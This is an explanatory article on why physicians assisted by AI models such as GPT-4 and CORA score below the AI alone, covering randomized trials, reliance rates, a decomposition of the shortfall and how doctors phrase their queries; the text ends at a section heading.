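# Why AI-assisted professionals underperform the AI they are using

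## Doctors with GPT-4 scored below GPT-4 alone

Doctors and other professionals increasingly work with AI systems that can attempt their whole task. A doctor can describe a patient to a chatbot and, within seconds, get a list of possible diagnoses with reasons for each. To test whether this helps, researchers compare three scores on the same cases: professionals without the AI, professionals with it, and the AI alone. In several studies, doctors with an AI scored lower than the same AI alone, sometimes much lower. This is surprising because most people would expect the doctors with the AI to score highest, or at least to match the AI by copying its answers.

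In a study's AI-alone arm, the model answers the cases and no professional decides. In the assisted arm, professionals answer with access to the model. The shortfall is the AI-alone arm's score minus the assisted arm's score, so it is positive when the professionals did worse than the model. A 2026 article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, titled *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, points out that a positive shortfall is hard to reconcile with the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, which is roughly the idea that adding a computer to a person is an improvement.

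### The diagnostic trial of 2024

The best-known example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial from Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the University of Virginia and several other institutions. It enrolled 50 US physicians, 26 of them attendings (fully trained) and 24 residents (still in training), nearly all in internal medicine. Half could use GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model, through the chatbot ChatGPT Plus, along with their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only their usual resources and were told not to use language models. Everyone had one hour to work through up to six cases and was told to put quality ahead of finishing. Nobody got training in how to question the chatbot, which the researchers defended as a fair picture of how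 hospitals were introducing such tools.

The study used six vignettes, which are written cases, usually based on a real patient, for participants to solve. They came from a set of 105 that researchers had used to evaluate diagnostic software in the 1990s. Each included the history, physical examination and laboratory results a doctor would have after a first evaluation. Nobody has ever published the cases, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The team also replaced terms that would give the answer away to anyone who knew them. For instance, "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash.

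Each physician filled in a grid with three candidate diagnoses, the case findings for and against each, one most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as further tests. Each plausible candidate earned one point. The findings for a diagnosis earned up to two points, and so did the findings against it, for a maximum of twelve points across the three diagnoses. The final diagnosis earned at most two. The score therefore mostly measures written reasoning, and a score of 92% does not mean that the right diagnosis came up in 92 of 100 cases. Two physicians graded each case without knowing which group it came from, and they met to resolve any large disagreement.

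The median score per case was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for physicians without it. After adjusting for differences between cases and between physicians, the researchers estimated that access to GPT-4 raised scores by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. The result for the final diagnosis alone was similar. Physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of getting it right, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.8.

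A researcher also gave the same six cases to GPT-4 alone, three times, and submitted its answers for grading alongside the physicians' answers. GPT-4's median score was 92%, 16 points above the median for physicians who used it. The team called this result unexpected.

The physicians did use GPT-4, which rules out the simplest explanation for their lower scores, that they ignored it altogether. Technical problems destroyed three of the 25 chat logs, but in all 22 that survived, the physician had used GPT-4.

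### A second trial with almost no shortfall

Much the same team ran another trial at almost the same time, with the same model, and got a different result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians five vignettes about management, which means deciding what to do for a patient rather than diagnosing them. Management questions often have no single right answer. The researchers give the example of a two-centimeter nodule found by chance in a hospital patient's lung. An immediate biopsy makes sense if the patient is unlikely to come back, while a series of scans makes sense if the patient doesn't have long to live anyway. The physicians received the information in each vignette in stages, so they had to revise their plans as they went.

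GPT-4 did help physicians in this study. Those with access averaged 43.0 points out of 100 and those without it averaged 35.7, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone, prompted five times on each case, averaged 43.7, less than one point above the physicians who had access to it.

So a doctor using a capable model does not always score below it. The management result is imprecise, however. The confidence interval for the difference between assisted physicians and GPT-4 alone runs from 9.0 points below the model to 7.2 points above it, so there could well be a moderate shortfall.

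Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* that the task, the available information, the scoring or the interaction with the model could each explain why the two trials differed. GPT-4 alone led the unaided physicians by 16 points in the diagnostic trial, in the researchers' adjusted estimate, but by only about 7 in the management trial, with an interval that just includes zero. Physicians lose little by departing from a model that is only slightly better than they are. The assisted physicians in the management trial also spent about two minutes longer on each case than the unaided ones, whereas the diagnostic trial found no such increase. They may have engaged more with the advice, although the benefit of using GPT-4 was still 5.4 points after adjusting for time.

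### What the authors told the New York Times

The best-known explanations for the 2024 result come from interviews with two co-authors in a November 2024 New York Times article, not from the journal article itself. Adam Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess who had read the chat logs, said that doctors did not listen to the AI when they disagreed with it. Jonathan Chen of Stanford said the logs also showed that many doctors had used the chatbot like a search engine, asking it narrow questions, and that only a fraction had realized they could paste in the whole case and ask for a complete answer.

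Both remarks are plausible, and both men had the logs. But they describe different failures, which usually don't occur in the same case. The model can give a correct diagnosis for the doctor to reject only if the doctor has entered enough of the case, and a doctor who only asks what can cause a lacy rash has not. To tell which failure occurred, a researcher needs to know, for each case, what the doctor thought at the start, whether the right answer appeared in the log, and what the doctor finally wrote down.

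The trial was not designed to explain this result. Goh and colleagues randomized only access to GPT-4. They did not vary how doctors phrased their questions or whether the model agreed with them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, October 2026), a critical review, notes that the trial did not test poor prompting, attachment to a first diagnosis or dismissal of contrary advice, so all three remain hypotheses. Barone and colleagues likewise note that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

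The journal article is more cautious than the newspaper version. It offers only a similar explanation to Chen's: a language model's output depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, so training or ready-made prompts might help. The trial provides a little evidence for this. Among physicians who already used language models more than once a month, those with access to GPT-4 scored 5 points higher than those without it; among the rest, they scored 0.5 points lower. This pattern is consistent with prompting skill making a difference, but the interval for the experienced users runs from −7 to 16, so there may be no effect. A later coding of the chat logs found no style of input associated with higher scores.

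Part of the gap may also have nothing to do with how doctors treat advice. In the AI-alone arm, GPT-4 received the complete vignette and a prompt that the researchers had developed over several rounds using published guidance on prompting, rather than the questions that doctors asked. It scored 92% under those conditions, and the advice the doctors saw may have been much worse. The 92% also rests on only three runs through six cases. The researchers formally compared it with the scores of the unaided physicians, not the assisted ones, and the interval for that difference runs from 2 to 30 points. Answer length may matter too. A rubric that gives points for each finding can reward longer answers, and a model easily writes a full answer, while the assisted physicians took a median of under nine minutes per case. In the management trial, longer answers did tend to score higher, by about 0.3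 points per 100 characters, and wrong answers lost no points. When the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit of assistance fell from 6.5 to 3.7 points. That adjustment compares assisted with unaided physicians, so it can't be applied directly to the AI-alone arm, and it may overcorrect, since an answer can be longer because it contains more that is right. Still, the 16-point gap does not measure how much good advice the doctors ignored.

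### How common the pattern is

The largest meta-analyses compare physicians with and without a model, so they don't show whether the model would have done better alone. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that assistance improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (Hedges' g). An update with studies up to June 2026 (summarized in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses*, 2026) covers 42 studies and found an effect of 0.22, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.27. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves the average physician from the 50th to roughly the 59th percentile of unaided colleagues. The gain is real but small, and it barely changed as the number of studies nearly tripled.

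Comparing assisted doctors with the AI they use requires scores for doctors alone, the AI alone, and doctors using the AI, and fewer studies report all three. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. They concluded that in studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using it did not always outperform it. Their pooled figures are very uncertain. Assistance raised scores that combine diagnosis and management by 4.88 points, but this estimate comes from two studies, and the next study's result should fall between −32 and 41.

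Research on AI systems in general, not only language models, has found similar results. The trade magazine Medical Economics reported in August 2026 on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with humans and AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining the two improved results when humans alone were better than the AI, but when the AI alone was better, adding a human made results worse than the AI's own. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the pair rarely reaches full complementarity, which means outperforming both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

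*RareLens* (2026) describes an AI system for rare diseases and a test that counted only full end-to-end success. The system alone succeeded in 21.3% of cases, physicians with the system in 10.0%, and physicians without it in 0.8%. Physicians therefore succeeded about twelve times as often with the system as without it, but less than half as often as the system alone.

One way to compare these results is to divide the doctors' improvement with assistance by the gap between unaided doctors and the AI alone, which gives the share of the model's lead that the doctors gained.

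| Study | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Shortfall (points) | Share of the AI's lead that doctors gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 16 | 11% |
| The management trial (means) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 0.7 | 91% |
| *RareLens* (full success) | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% | 11.3 | 45% |

The shares are rough because the scales differ and each share is calculated from uncertain scores. But they vary so widely that doctors do not seem to pass on a fixed fraction of a model's knowledge.

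The gain from assistance can also be larger than it was in the 2024 trial. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians went from 70.8% to 82.6% correct with assistance. Other randomized trials have tested open-ended diagnosis, although Sánchez describes the 2024 trial as the only one. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (June 2026) gave open-ended kidney cases to 97 participants. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2024 vignettes with a custom system and found that assisted clinicians scored a few points below the AI alone, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

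The diagnostic trial of GPT-4 took place in November and December 2023, and the management trial ended in April 2024. Models have improved since then. JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, reported in 2026 that OpenAI's later model o1-preview had outperformed physicians on several clinical reasoning tasks. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) compared eight models on difficult published cases. GPT-4 was not among them, and GPT-5.6-Sol came first. Of the 50 physicians in the diagnostic trial, 29 used language models less than once a month or had barely used one, and such a group would probably be hard to recruit today. The trial's figures of 92% and 76% are therefore poor guides to what happens in a clinic now. Why doctors with AI score below the AI alone is, if anything, a more pressing question than it was. If models improve faster than doctors' use of them, the shortfall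 will grow even while doctors with AI get better every year.

### From the question to the decision

Accuracy can drop at four steps between a patient's case and a doctor's final answer. First, the doctor types a question, and the model cannot use anything the question leaves out. Second, the model's answer may lean toward an opinion the doctor included in the question. This is a form of anchoring, in which an earlier opinion sways a later judgment, and it affects models as well as people. Third, the doctor compares the answer with a view already formed, and may give the answer too little weight because it disagrees. Fourth, the doctor makes a decision, and may not act even on convincing advice, for reasons such as a shortage of time or the prospect of having to defend the choice to a colleague or a court.

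Chen's remark concerns the first of these steps and Rodman's the third. The two problems need different remedies. Software that passes the whole record to the model would address missing information, but it would not help a doctor who reads the right diagnosis and dismisses it. Dismissing the model's advice is not always a mistake, since the models are sometimes wrong and overruling one may protect the patient. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need a record of the doctor's first answer, the model's advice and the doctor's last answer for each case, not just the doctor's final score.

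## Counting the good advice refused and the bad advice accepted

To obtain those three answers, researchers usually have participants answer a case alone, see the AI's answer, and then keep or change their first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice, and 20 of them used this procedure. Each of the three answers is either right or wrong, so a decision can turn out in eight ways. Counting the decisions of each kind lets researchers split a shortfall exactly into its parts.

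### Two rates and one equation

Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is wrong and the AI's is right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, call the share of such cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer relative AI reliance (RAIR). When the doctor is right and the AI is wrong, the share of cases in which the doctor keeps the right answer is relative self-reliance (RSR). As formulas:

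RAIR = right advice adopted ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = own right answers kept ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both rates run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Someone who copies the AI every time has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who ignores it has the reverse. To score high on both, a person has to tell good advice from bad.

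Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI are initially both right or both wrong. If a doctor and an AI agree from the start and the doctor changes nothing, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Excluding these cases makes sense for measuring reliance, but they still count toward the final score, so an account of the shortfall has to include them.

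The simplest account starts from the AI's score, which anyone can match by copying every answer. Each override then either gains a right answer or loses one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for yes-or-no decisions: final accuracy minus the AI's accuracy equals correct overrides minus wrong overrides. If an AI is right on 7 of 10 cases, someone who overrides it three times can finish with between 4 and 10 right answers, depending on which three they pick.

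Knowing the person's first answer splits each kind of override in two:

assisted score − AI score = own right answers kept against wrong advice − right advice refused − right answers dropped although the AI agreed + errors fixed when both were wrong

The equation holds for any task with right and wrong answers. When the AI is right, the professional can end up wrong only by refusing its advice or by dropping a right answer they had both reached. When the AI is wrong, the professional can end up right only by keeping their own right answer or by finding one that both had missed.

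Accepting bad advice cannot by itself make a professional less accurate than the AI. A doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis for the AI's incorrect one does worse than they would have alone, but no worse than the AI, which got the same case wrong. Accepting bad advice does remove correct answers that could have offset the errors from refusing good advice.

### Where 36 decisions went

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the 2026 study by Tirtha Chanda and colleagues in which physicians improved from 70.8% to 82.6%, reports enough to fill in the whole equation. Its AI system, CORA, searches medical guidelines and a textbook before answering and shows the passages it used. Here it ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers. Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions on dermatology, for a total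 of 736 decisions. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong. For each question, they chose an option alone, saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that choice, and then kept or changed their own.

The eight counts below come from adding and subtracting totals in the paper. For example, the physicians' first answer was right 521 times, and CORA contradicted them in 48 of those cases, so both were right 473 times. CORA was also right in 171 cases where the physician was wrong, so it was right 644 times in total, or 87.5% of the time.

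| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Decisions | What the physician did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 467 | Kept a right answer the AI shared |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Dropped a right answer although the AI agreed |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 | Gave up a right answer for a wrong one |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 | Adopted right advice |
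| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 | Refused right advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Fixed an error both had made |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 | Stayed wrong |

The assisted physicians were right 608 times, 36 fewer than CORA, a shortfall of 4.9 percentage points. The equation breaks down the difference as 31 − 61 − 6 + 0 = −36. By the measure used in the earlier comparison of studies, the physicians closed about 71% of the gap between their unassisted performance and the AI's.

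Refused good advice is by far the largest item. If the physicians had still kept their own right answers as often as they did, they would have needed to adopt right advice in 146 of 171 cases to match CORA, a RAIR of about 85%. Their actual RAIR was 64%. The RSR estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%), but any value in that range puts the RAIR needed to match CORA between about 81% and 89%, which is above the 71% upper limit of the confidence interval for their actual RAIR.

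The physicians would not have matched CORA just by resisting its wrong advice. If they had kept all 48 of the right answers that CORA contradicted, they would still have finished 19 decisions behind it. If they had also kept the six right answers they dropped even though CORA agreed, they would have been 13 behind.

Still, physicians had plenty of room to beat the AI. Either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right in 692 of the 736 decisions, so a physician who always picked the better of the two would have scored 94%. Copying CORA every time would have scored 87.5%. The 6.5-point difference comes from the 48 cases in which only the physician was right, and is the most that physicians' first answers could have added to CORA's score.

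The study had no group of physicians who reconsidered their answers without AI, so some of the improvement could come from thinking twice. The counts make that less likely, because all 110 corrections came in cases where CORA had supplied the right answer and none came in the 44 where it had not. This isn't conclusive, since those 44 questions were presumably harder and CORA's wrong answers may have misled the physicians.

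### The same skill, a different shortfall

The physicians adopted right advice about as often (64.3%) as they resisted wrong advice (64.6%). They still did worse than CORA because there were 171 cases in which only CORA was right and 48 in which only the physician was. Compared with always following CORA, they lost 61 correct decisions by refusing about a third of the good advice and gained 31 by resisting about two-thirds of the bad advice. With 100 cases of each kind, the same two rates would have put the physicians about 29 decisions ahead of the AI.

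Professionals can fall further behind the AI without getting worse at judging its advice. As a model improves, there are fewer cases in which only the professional is right, so each refusal is more likely to be a mistake. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how often a person must follow the AI to have any chance of matching its accuracy, however well they choose when to override it. The minimum is 40% of cases when the AI is right 70% of the time, and 80% when it is right 90% of the time.

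Low reliance on a weak AI, however, does not necessarily hurt performance. Schemmer and colleagues introduced the two rates in an experiment where about 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI would be right on exactly half. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a RAIR of 30%, less than half the CORA physicians' rate, yet they scored higher than the AI. Another group, who also saw which words had influenced the verdict, had a higher RAIR of 39% with no clear change in RSR, so they were not simply agreeing with the AI more often.

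Professionals can be far more reluctant to take an AI's advice than the CORA physicians were. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions each, on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. The simulated AI was right on 19 of the 24 images, and the dermatologists knew its accuracy was about 80%. They refused correct advice in 1,245 of 1,384 cases, which gives a RAIR of 10%.

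| Study | First answers right | AI right | Final answers right | RAIR | RSR | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, verdict only | 55.5% | 50.0% | 53.9% | 30% | 72% | −3.9 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, with explanation | 53.9% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 39% | 69% | −6.3 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% | 64% | 65% | 4.9 |
| Küper and colleagues | 63.9% | 79.2% | 64.9% | 10% | 86% | 14.2 |

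Küper and colleagues published all eight counts, so the equation can be filled in directly: 487 − 1,245 − 6 + 3 = −761. Over 5,352 decisions, the dermatologists were right 761 fewer times than the AI. They were very good at resisting wrong advice, but this hardly helped because they resisted right advice almost as firmly. They would have needed a RAIR of about 65% to match the AI.

The 10% figure overstates how stubborn the dermatologists were. They answered on a slider from 0 to 100, and for a malignant lesion the researchers counted only answers of 61 or higher as correct. A dermatologist who first put such a lesion at 30, then moved to 55 after seeing the AI call it malignant, had taken the advice quite seriously but was still counted as refusing it. A multiple-choice question doesn't allow such partial shifts, which is one reason not to attribute the gap between 10% and 64% to a difference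 between the two groups of doctors.

### Counts that mislead

Even with the right formula, the counts depend on how a study collects the first answer. In the CORA study, only minutes passed between the two answers, and physicians rarely dropped a right answer that matched the AI's. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 ear images alone and then, three months later, the same images with an AI's predictions. Of the 1,300 diagnoses, 46 went from right to wrong, and in 33 of those the AI's prediction matched the clinician's first answer. The researchers think this happened because clinicians sometimes diagnose the same image differently when they see it again three months later.

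Those 33 lost answers make up about half of the shortfall, and distrust of the AI does not explain them. The assisted clinicians made 1,171 correct diagnoses, 64 fewer than the 1,235 that correspond to the AI's 95% accuracy. Without the 33 losses, they would have been only 31 behind. The same inconsistency must also affect the other counts, since some clinicians who seem to have refused or adopted advice may just have seen the image differently the second time.

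Asking people for a first answer may also make them reluctant to change it, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. In many workplaces, nobody writes down an opinion before looking at the AI's, so the refusal rates in these experiments could be higher than those in everyday use.

Researchers also use the same terms for different outcomes, and Raees and Papangelis found three naming schemes. In the oldest, any wrong final answer after wrong advice is "over-reliance", even if the person was already wrong before seeing the AI's advice, and any wrong final answer after right advice is "under-reliance". By that scheme, the CORA physicians over-relied 61 times and under-relied 67 times, but the 61 include 44 cases in which the physician was wrong from the start. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the other 17, in which a physician gave up a right answer, compared with 61 refusals of right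 advice. Küper and colleagues count a doctor who corrects a mistake by taking the AI's advice as showing "beneficial overreliance".

These labels depend only on how the answers turned out, not on whether the person had good reason to act that way. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a proper statistical basis. A refusal that proves wrong may have been reasonable when the doctor made it. But this doesn't matter for working out where right answers were lost.

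There is also little evidence about professionals. Of the 22 studies in the review, ten used RAIR, but 20 tested lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks in which they had no expertise.

### When the citations looked convincing

The CORA physicians' overall rates combine two situations in which they treated advice very differently. They adopted right advice in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) when they judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 17 of 50 (34%) when they judged that none did. They resisted wrong advice better when no passage seemed supportive, keeping their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (an RSR of 92%), compared with 8 of 23 (34.8%) when at least one did.

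Chanda and colleagues see this as a safety problem with systems that cite sources. A passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and a physician who takes it as proof may drop a correct diagnosis. That happened in 15 of the 23 cases where a passage seemed to support a wrong answer.

The physicians' impressions of the citations did help indicate whether to trust CORA's answer, however. Among cases in which exactly one of the two, the physician or CORA, was right at first, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%) when a citation seemed supportive and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. But the physicians seem to have read too much into unconvincing citations. Even in those 75 cases, CORA was right twice as often as they were, yet they adopted its right answers only about a third of the time. More than half of all the refusals of right advice, 33 of 61, came from these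 cases.

The physicians would have been right more often in both situations if they had simply copied CORA. With seemingly supportive citations, they were right in 101 of the 144 cases, against 121 for CORA. Without such citations, they were right in 40 of 75, against 50. The drop in resistance to wrong advice, the paper's most dramatic figure, therefore explains less of the shortfall than the many refusals of good advice do, though it may well matter more to a patient whose doctor gave up the right diagnosis.

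The figures on resistance rest on few decisions, 23 with seemingly supportive citations and 25 without. The confidence intervals are wide, from 17% to 53% and from 79% to 100%, although they don't overlap. A bigger weakness is that the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who was already sure that the answer was wrong may have judged the passages more harshly. The researchers told physicians to rate support separately from whether they believed the answer, and repeated this above every passage, but physicians may not always have managed it. Convincing citations may have changed physicians' minds, or physicians may have found the citations convincing because they were already wavering. Chanda and colleagues propose testing this by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer,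 merely match its topic or contradict it, and giving some physicians no passages.

### Advice the professional never saw

In all of these studies, participants saw the AI's answer without having to ask for it. The CORA physicians typed nothing because the study's software gave the model the full question, and the 644 right answers in the model's score are the same answers the physicians saw. This makes the count of refused advice trustworthy, but the count can't capture anything lost through poor questions.

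With a chatbot, the shortfall has two parts:

shortfall = (AI-alone score − score of the advice shown) + (score of the advice shown − assisted score)

The equation with the four counts explains only the second part. The first part is zero by design in the CORA study, but it could be large in the 2024 diagnostic trial because the physicians wrote their own questions. An analysis that treated GPT-4's answers from the AI-alone arm as the advice in that trial would count some physicians as refusing a diagnosis that never appeared in their chat.

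## What professionals type into the chatbot

When GPT-4 worked alone in the 2024 diagnostic trial, it always received the whole vignette, but physicians using it chose what to type. If Chen is right that many of them used the chatbot like a search engine, part of the 16-point shortfall came from what they typed. Researchers can check this, at least roughly, because most of the trial's chat logs survive.

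### How a narrow question hides the answer

*A Case of Cholesterol Embolism Syndrome (CES)* (Xian and Hui, 2026) describes a 56-year-old man who came to an emergency department after three days of pain in his toes. He had diabetes, high blood pressure and coronary artery disease, and a month earlier doctors had used a catheter to open a narrowed artery in his heart. Blue, net-like patches covered his abdomen, back, legs and feet. His toes were cold, but the pulses in his feet were normal.

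He had cholesterol embolism, in which cholesterol crystals break off the wall of a diseased artery, often after a catheter has disturbed it, and block small blood vessels further along. The disease is easy to miss because each sign has many other possible causes. *Atheroembolic kidney disease* (Ștefan, Zugravu and colleagues, 2021) advises doctors to suspect it when a patient has failing kidneys, skin changes and a recent event that could have set it off.

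Now imagine that a doctor sees this man and thinks of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels that can cause a similar rash. The doctor types: "Can vasculitis cause a net-like rash and painful toes?" This query is constructed for illustration and doesn't come from any chat log. It contains only a small part of what the doctor knows:

| Finding in the published case | In the constructed query? | What it could tell the model |
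|---|---|---|
| Net-like rash | Yes | Fits vasculitis, cholesterol embolism and many other conditions |
| Painful toes | Yes | Fits many conditions |
| Cold toes with normal foot pulses | No | The blockage is probably in small vessels, not large arteries |
| Long history of arterial disease | No | The arteries may contain cholesterol deposits |
| Catheter procedure a month earlier | No | Something may have dislodged those deposits |
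| High eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) | No | Fits cholesterol embolism, but also some kinds of vasculitis |

The correct answer to the query is yes. A model could also accurately explain which kinds of vasculitis affect the toes and which blood tests to order, and the doctor would come away more confident in the wrong diagnosis. A careful model might list other causes or ask for more details. But the query leaves out the catheter, so nothing in it makes cholesterol embolism stand out from the other causes.

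The doctor in this example isn't careless. To someone thinking about vasculitis, a heart procedure a month ago looks like background, while the rash and the toes look like evidence. People tend to pick the facts that bear on the idea they already have, and the facts that would suggest a different idea are the ones most likely to stay out of the chat. The log would then show a sensible question and a correct reply, with no sign that anything had gone wrong. (Naming a suspected disease can also bias a model's answer when the rest of the case is there, which is a separate problem.)

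A question can also leave out too much even when it doesn't suggest a hypothesis. *Structured prompting as reusable clinical tools* contrasts "What causes joint pain?", which returns a generic textbook list, with a prompt that gets a much more specific answer by giving a woman's age, the joints affected, how long her morning stiffness lasts and two abnormal blood tests. But one of those tests, for antibodies against citrullinated peptides, points strongly to rheumatoid arthritis, so a doctor who knew to order it and mention it had already done most of the diagnostic reasoning. Advice to include the relevant details helps least when the doctor doesn't know which details are relevant, and pasting in everything avoids that problem.

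### Four ways of entering a case

*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians who gave GPT-4 more of the case scored higher, as the team expected. The team, which included Chen and Rodman, began by interviewing 22 physicians between May and July 2024. Each physician had worked through three vignettes with GPT-4, two on diagnosis and one on management. Most were early in their careers, and six had little or no experience with chatbots.

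Fifteen of the 22 pasted the entire vignette into the chat for at least one case. Many did so because it was easy, since pasting was faster than typing and the vignette already contained instructions GPT-4 could follow, such as to list three possible diagnoses. Others wanted a detailed answer and assumed they needed a detailed input to get one. One physician called this a "shotgun" approach, useful for getting a long list of ideas to skim. Two found the replies too wordy to be much help.

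Six had pasted only parts of a vignette, such as the laboratory results or the symptoms. Some wanted GPT-4 to focus on what mattered for their decision, and some worried that a whole case would be too much for it to process. Three of the six later tried pasting everything and concluded that selecting sections had been slower and seemed to produce less detailed replies.

Four physicians wrote a summary in their own words, usually to keep out details that might send GPT-4 "down rabbit holes". One disliked pasting in the case because it felt like outsourcing all of the thinking, and felt more involved when writing the summary. Another physician, who had tried both methods, noticed that GPT-4 picked up on parts of the pasted case that the summary had glossed over, the same kind of loss as in the cholesterol example.

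Seven physicians typed short queries, as they would in a search engine. They often did this when they already had a clear idea of their answer and needed only a fact or two to complete it. Some also wanted a short reply they could read quickly. One wanted to check whether the data supported an existing idea, and "not have a computer give me a diagnosis initially". Another couldn't give a reason and guessed that it was a habit from looking things up online. Two had trouble finding any question that produced a useful reply.

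These numbers add up to more than 22 because nine physicians changed their approach between cases. Some who were new to chatbots learned only partway through that they could paste in so much text, which supports Chen's remark that many doctors in the trial hadn't realized it. But most of the searchers understood what the chatbot could do and wanted something narrower than a full answer, so a lesson on pasting might not have changed what they typed.

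### Pasting the whole case did not raise scores

Three physicians then sorted the cases in the logs of the two GPT-4 trials into the four types, with at least two reading each log. If someone had used several approaches on one case, which was rare, the coders chose the one with the most text entered. The logs covered 95 diagnostic cases from 22 physicians and 158 management cases from 42 physicians. The most common approaches were pasting the whole case and typing short searches.

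No type scored higher than the others, on either the diagnostic or the management cases.

This counts against the search-engine explanation. Physicians who pasted the whole vignette gave GPT-4 nearly everything it received in the AI-alone arm, except the researchers' prompt. If missing information had caused most of the shortfall, those physicians should have scored close to 92% and well above the physicians who used GPT-4 like a search engine.

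The management trial is further evidence against it. Physicians in that trial used the same four approaches, including short searches, and still scored within a point of GPT-4 alone, so searching does not always lead to a large shortfall. However, GPT-4 had a smaller lead over unaided physicians there, so physicians also lost fewer points by asking a poor question.

The logs also show that physicians sometimes skipped the chatbot, but not often enough to explain much. One or two physicians didn't use it on four of the six diagnostic cases, for a total of at most 8 of the 95 cases. Even if skipping it had lowered the score by 16 points each time, the average would have fallen by only a little over one point.

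Still, the comparison between types is weak evidence, mainly because physicians chose their own approach. Suppose that pasting adds 10 points to any case. If physicians search when they would have scored 80 anyway and paste when they would have scored only 70, both groups end up at 80, and pasting looks useless. The interviews suggest that something like this happened, since physicians often searched when they already knew roughly what to answer. The statistical model adjusted for differences in physicians' overall ability and in the difficulty of cases, but it could not adjust for how well a particular physician happened to know a particular case. Siden and colleagues describe the risk of confounding as high.

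Other trials have the same problem. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a crossover study of 101 physicians, compared responses by whether and how much the physician had used the AI. The paper describes that analysis as exploratory and non-causal, because a physician's use of the AI may depend on the physician's skill and the difficulty of the case.

The number of cases is also a problem. When Goh and colleagues planned the diagnostic trial, they calculated that they would need 200 to 250 cases, split between two groups, to detect an 8-point difference. Siden and colleagues had 253 cases split between four types, and only 95 came from the trial with the large shortfall. Siden and colleagues could easily have missed an 8-point difference, which would be half the shortfall.

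No one graded GPT-4's replies. The physicians who pasted in the whole case may have received answers as good as those in the AI-alone arm and made little use of them, or they may have received worse answers because they lacked the researchers' carefully developed prompt. Siden and colleagues had hoped to record how physicians told GPT-4 what to do with a case, for instance by giving it a role or asking for a list of diagnoses, but they dropped this because the coders couldn't identify it reliably in the logs. Their result therefore concerns how much of the case physicians entered, and doesn't test the original journal article's explanation, which was the wording of the prompt. Grading the saved replies would show how good the advice was.

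### The same facts, one message at a time

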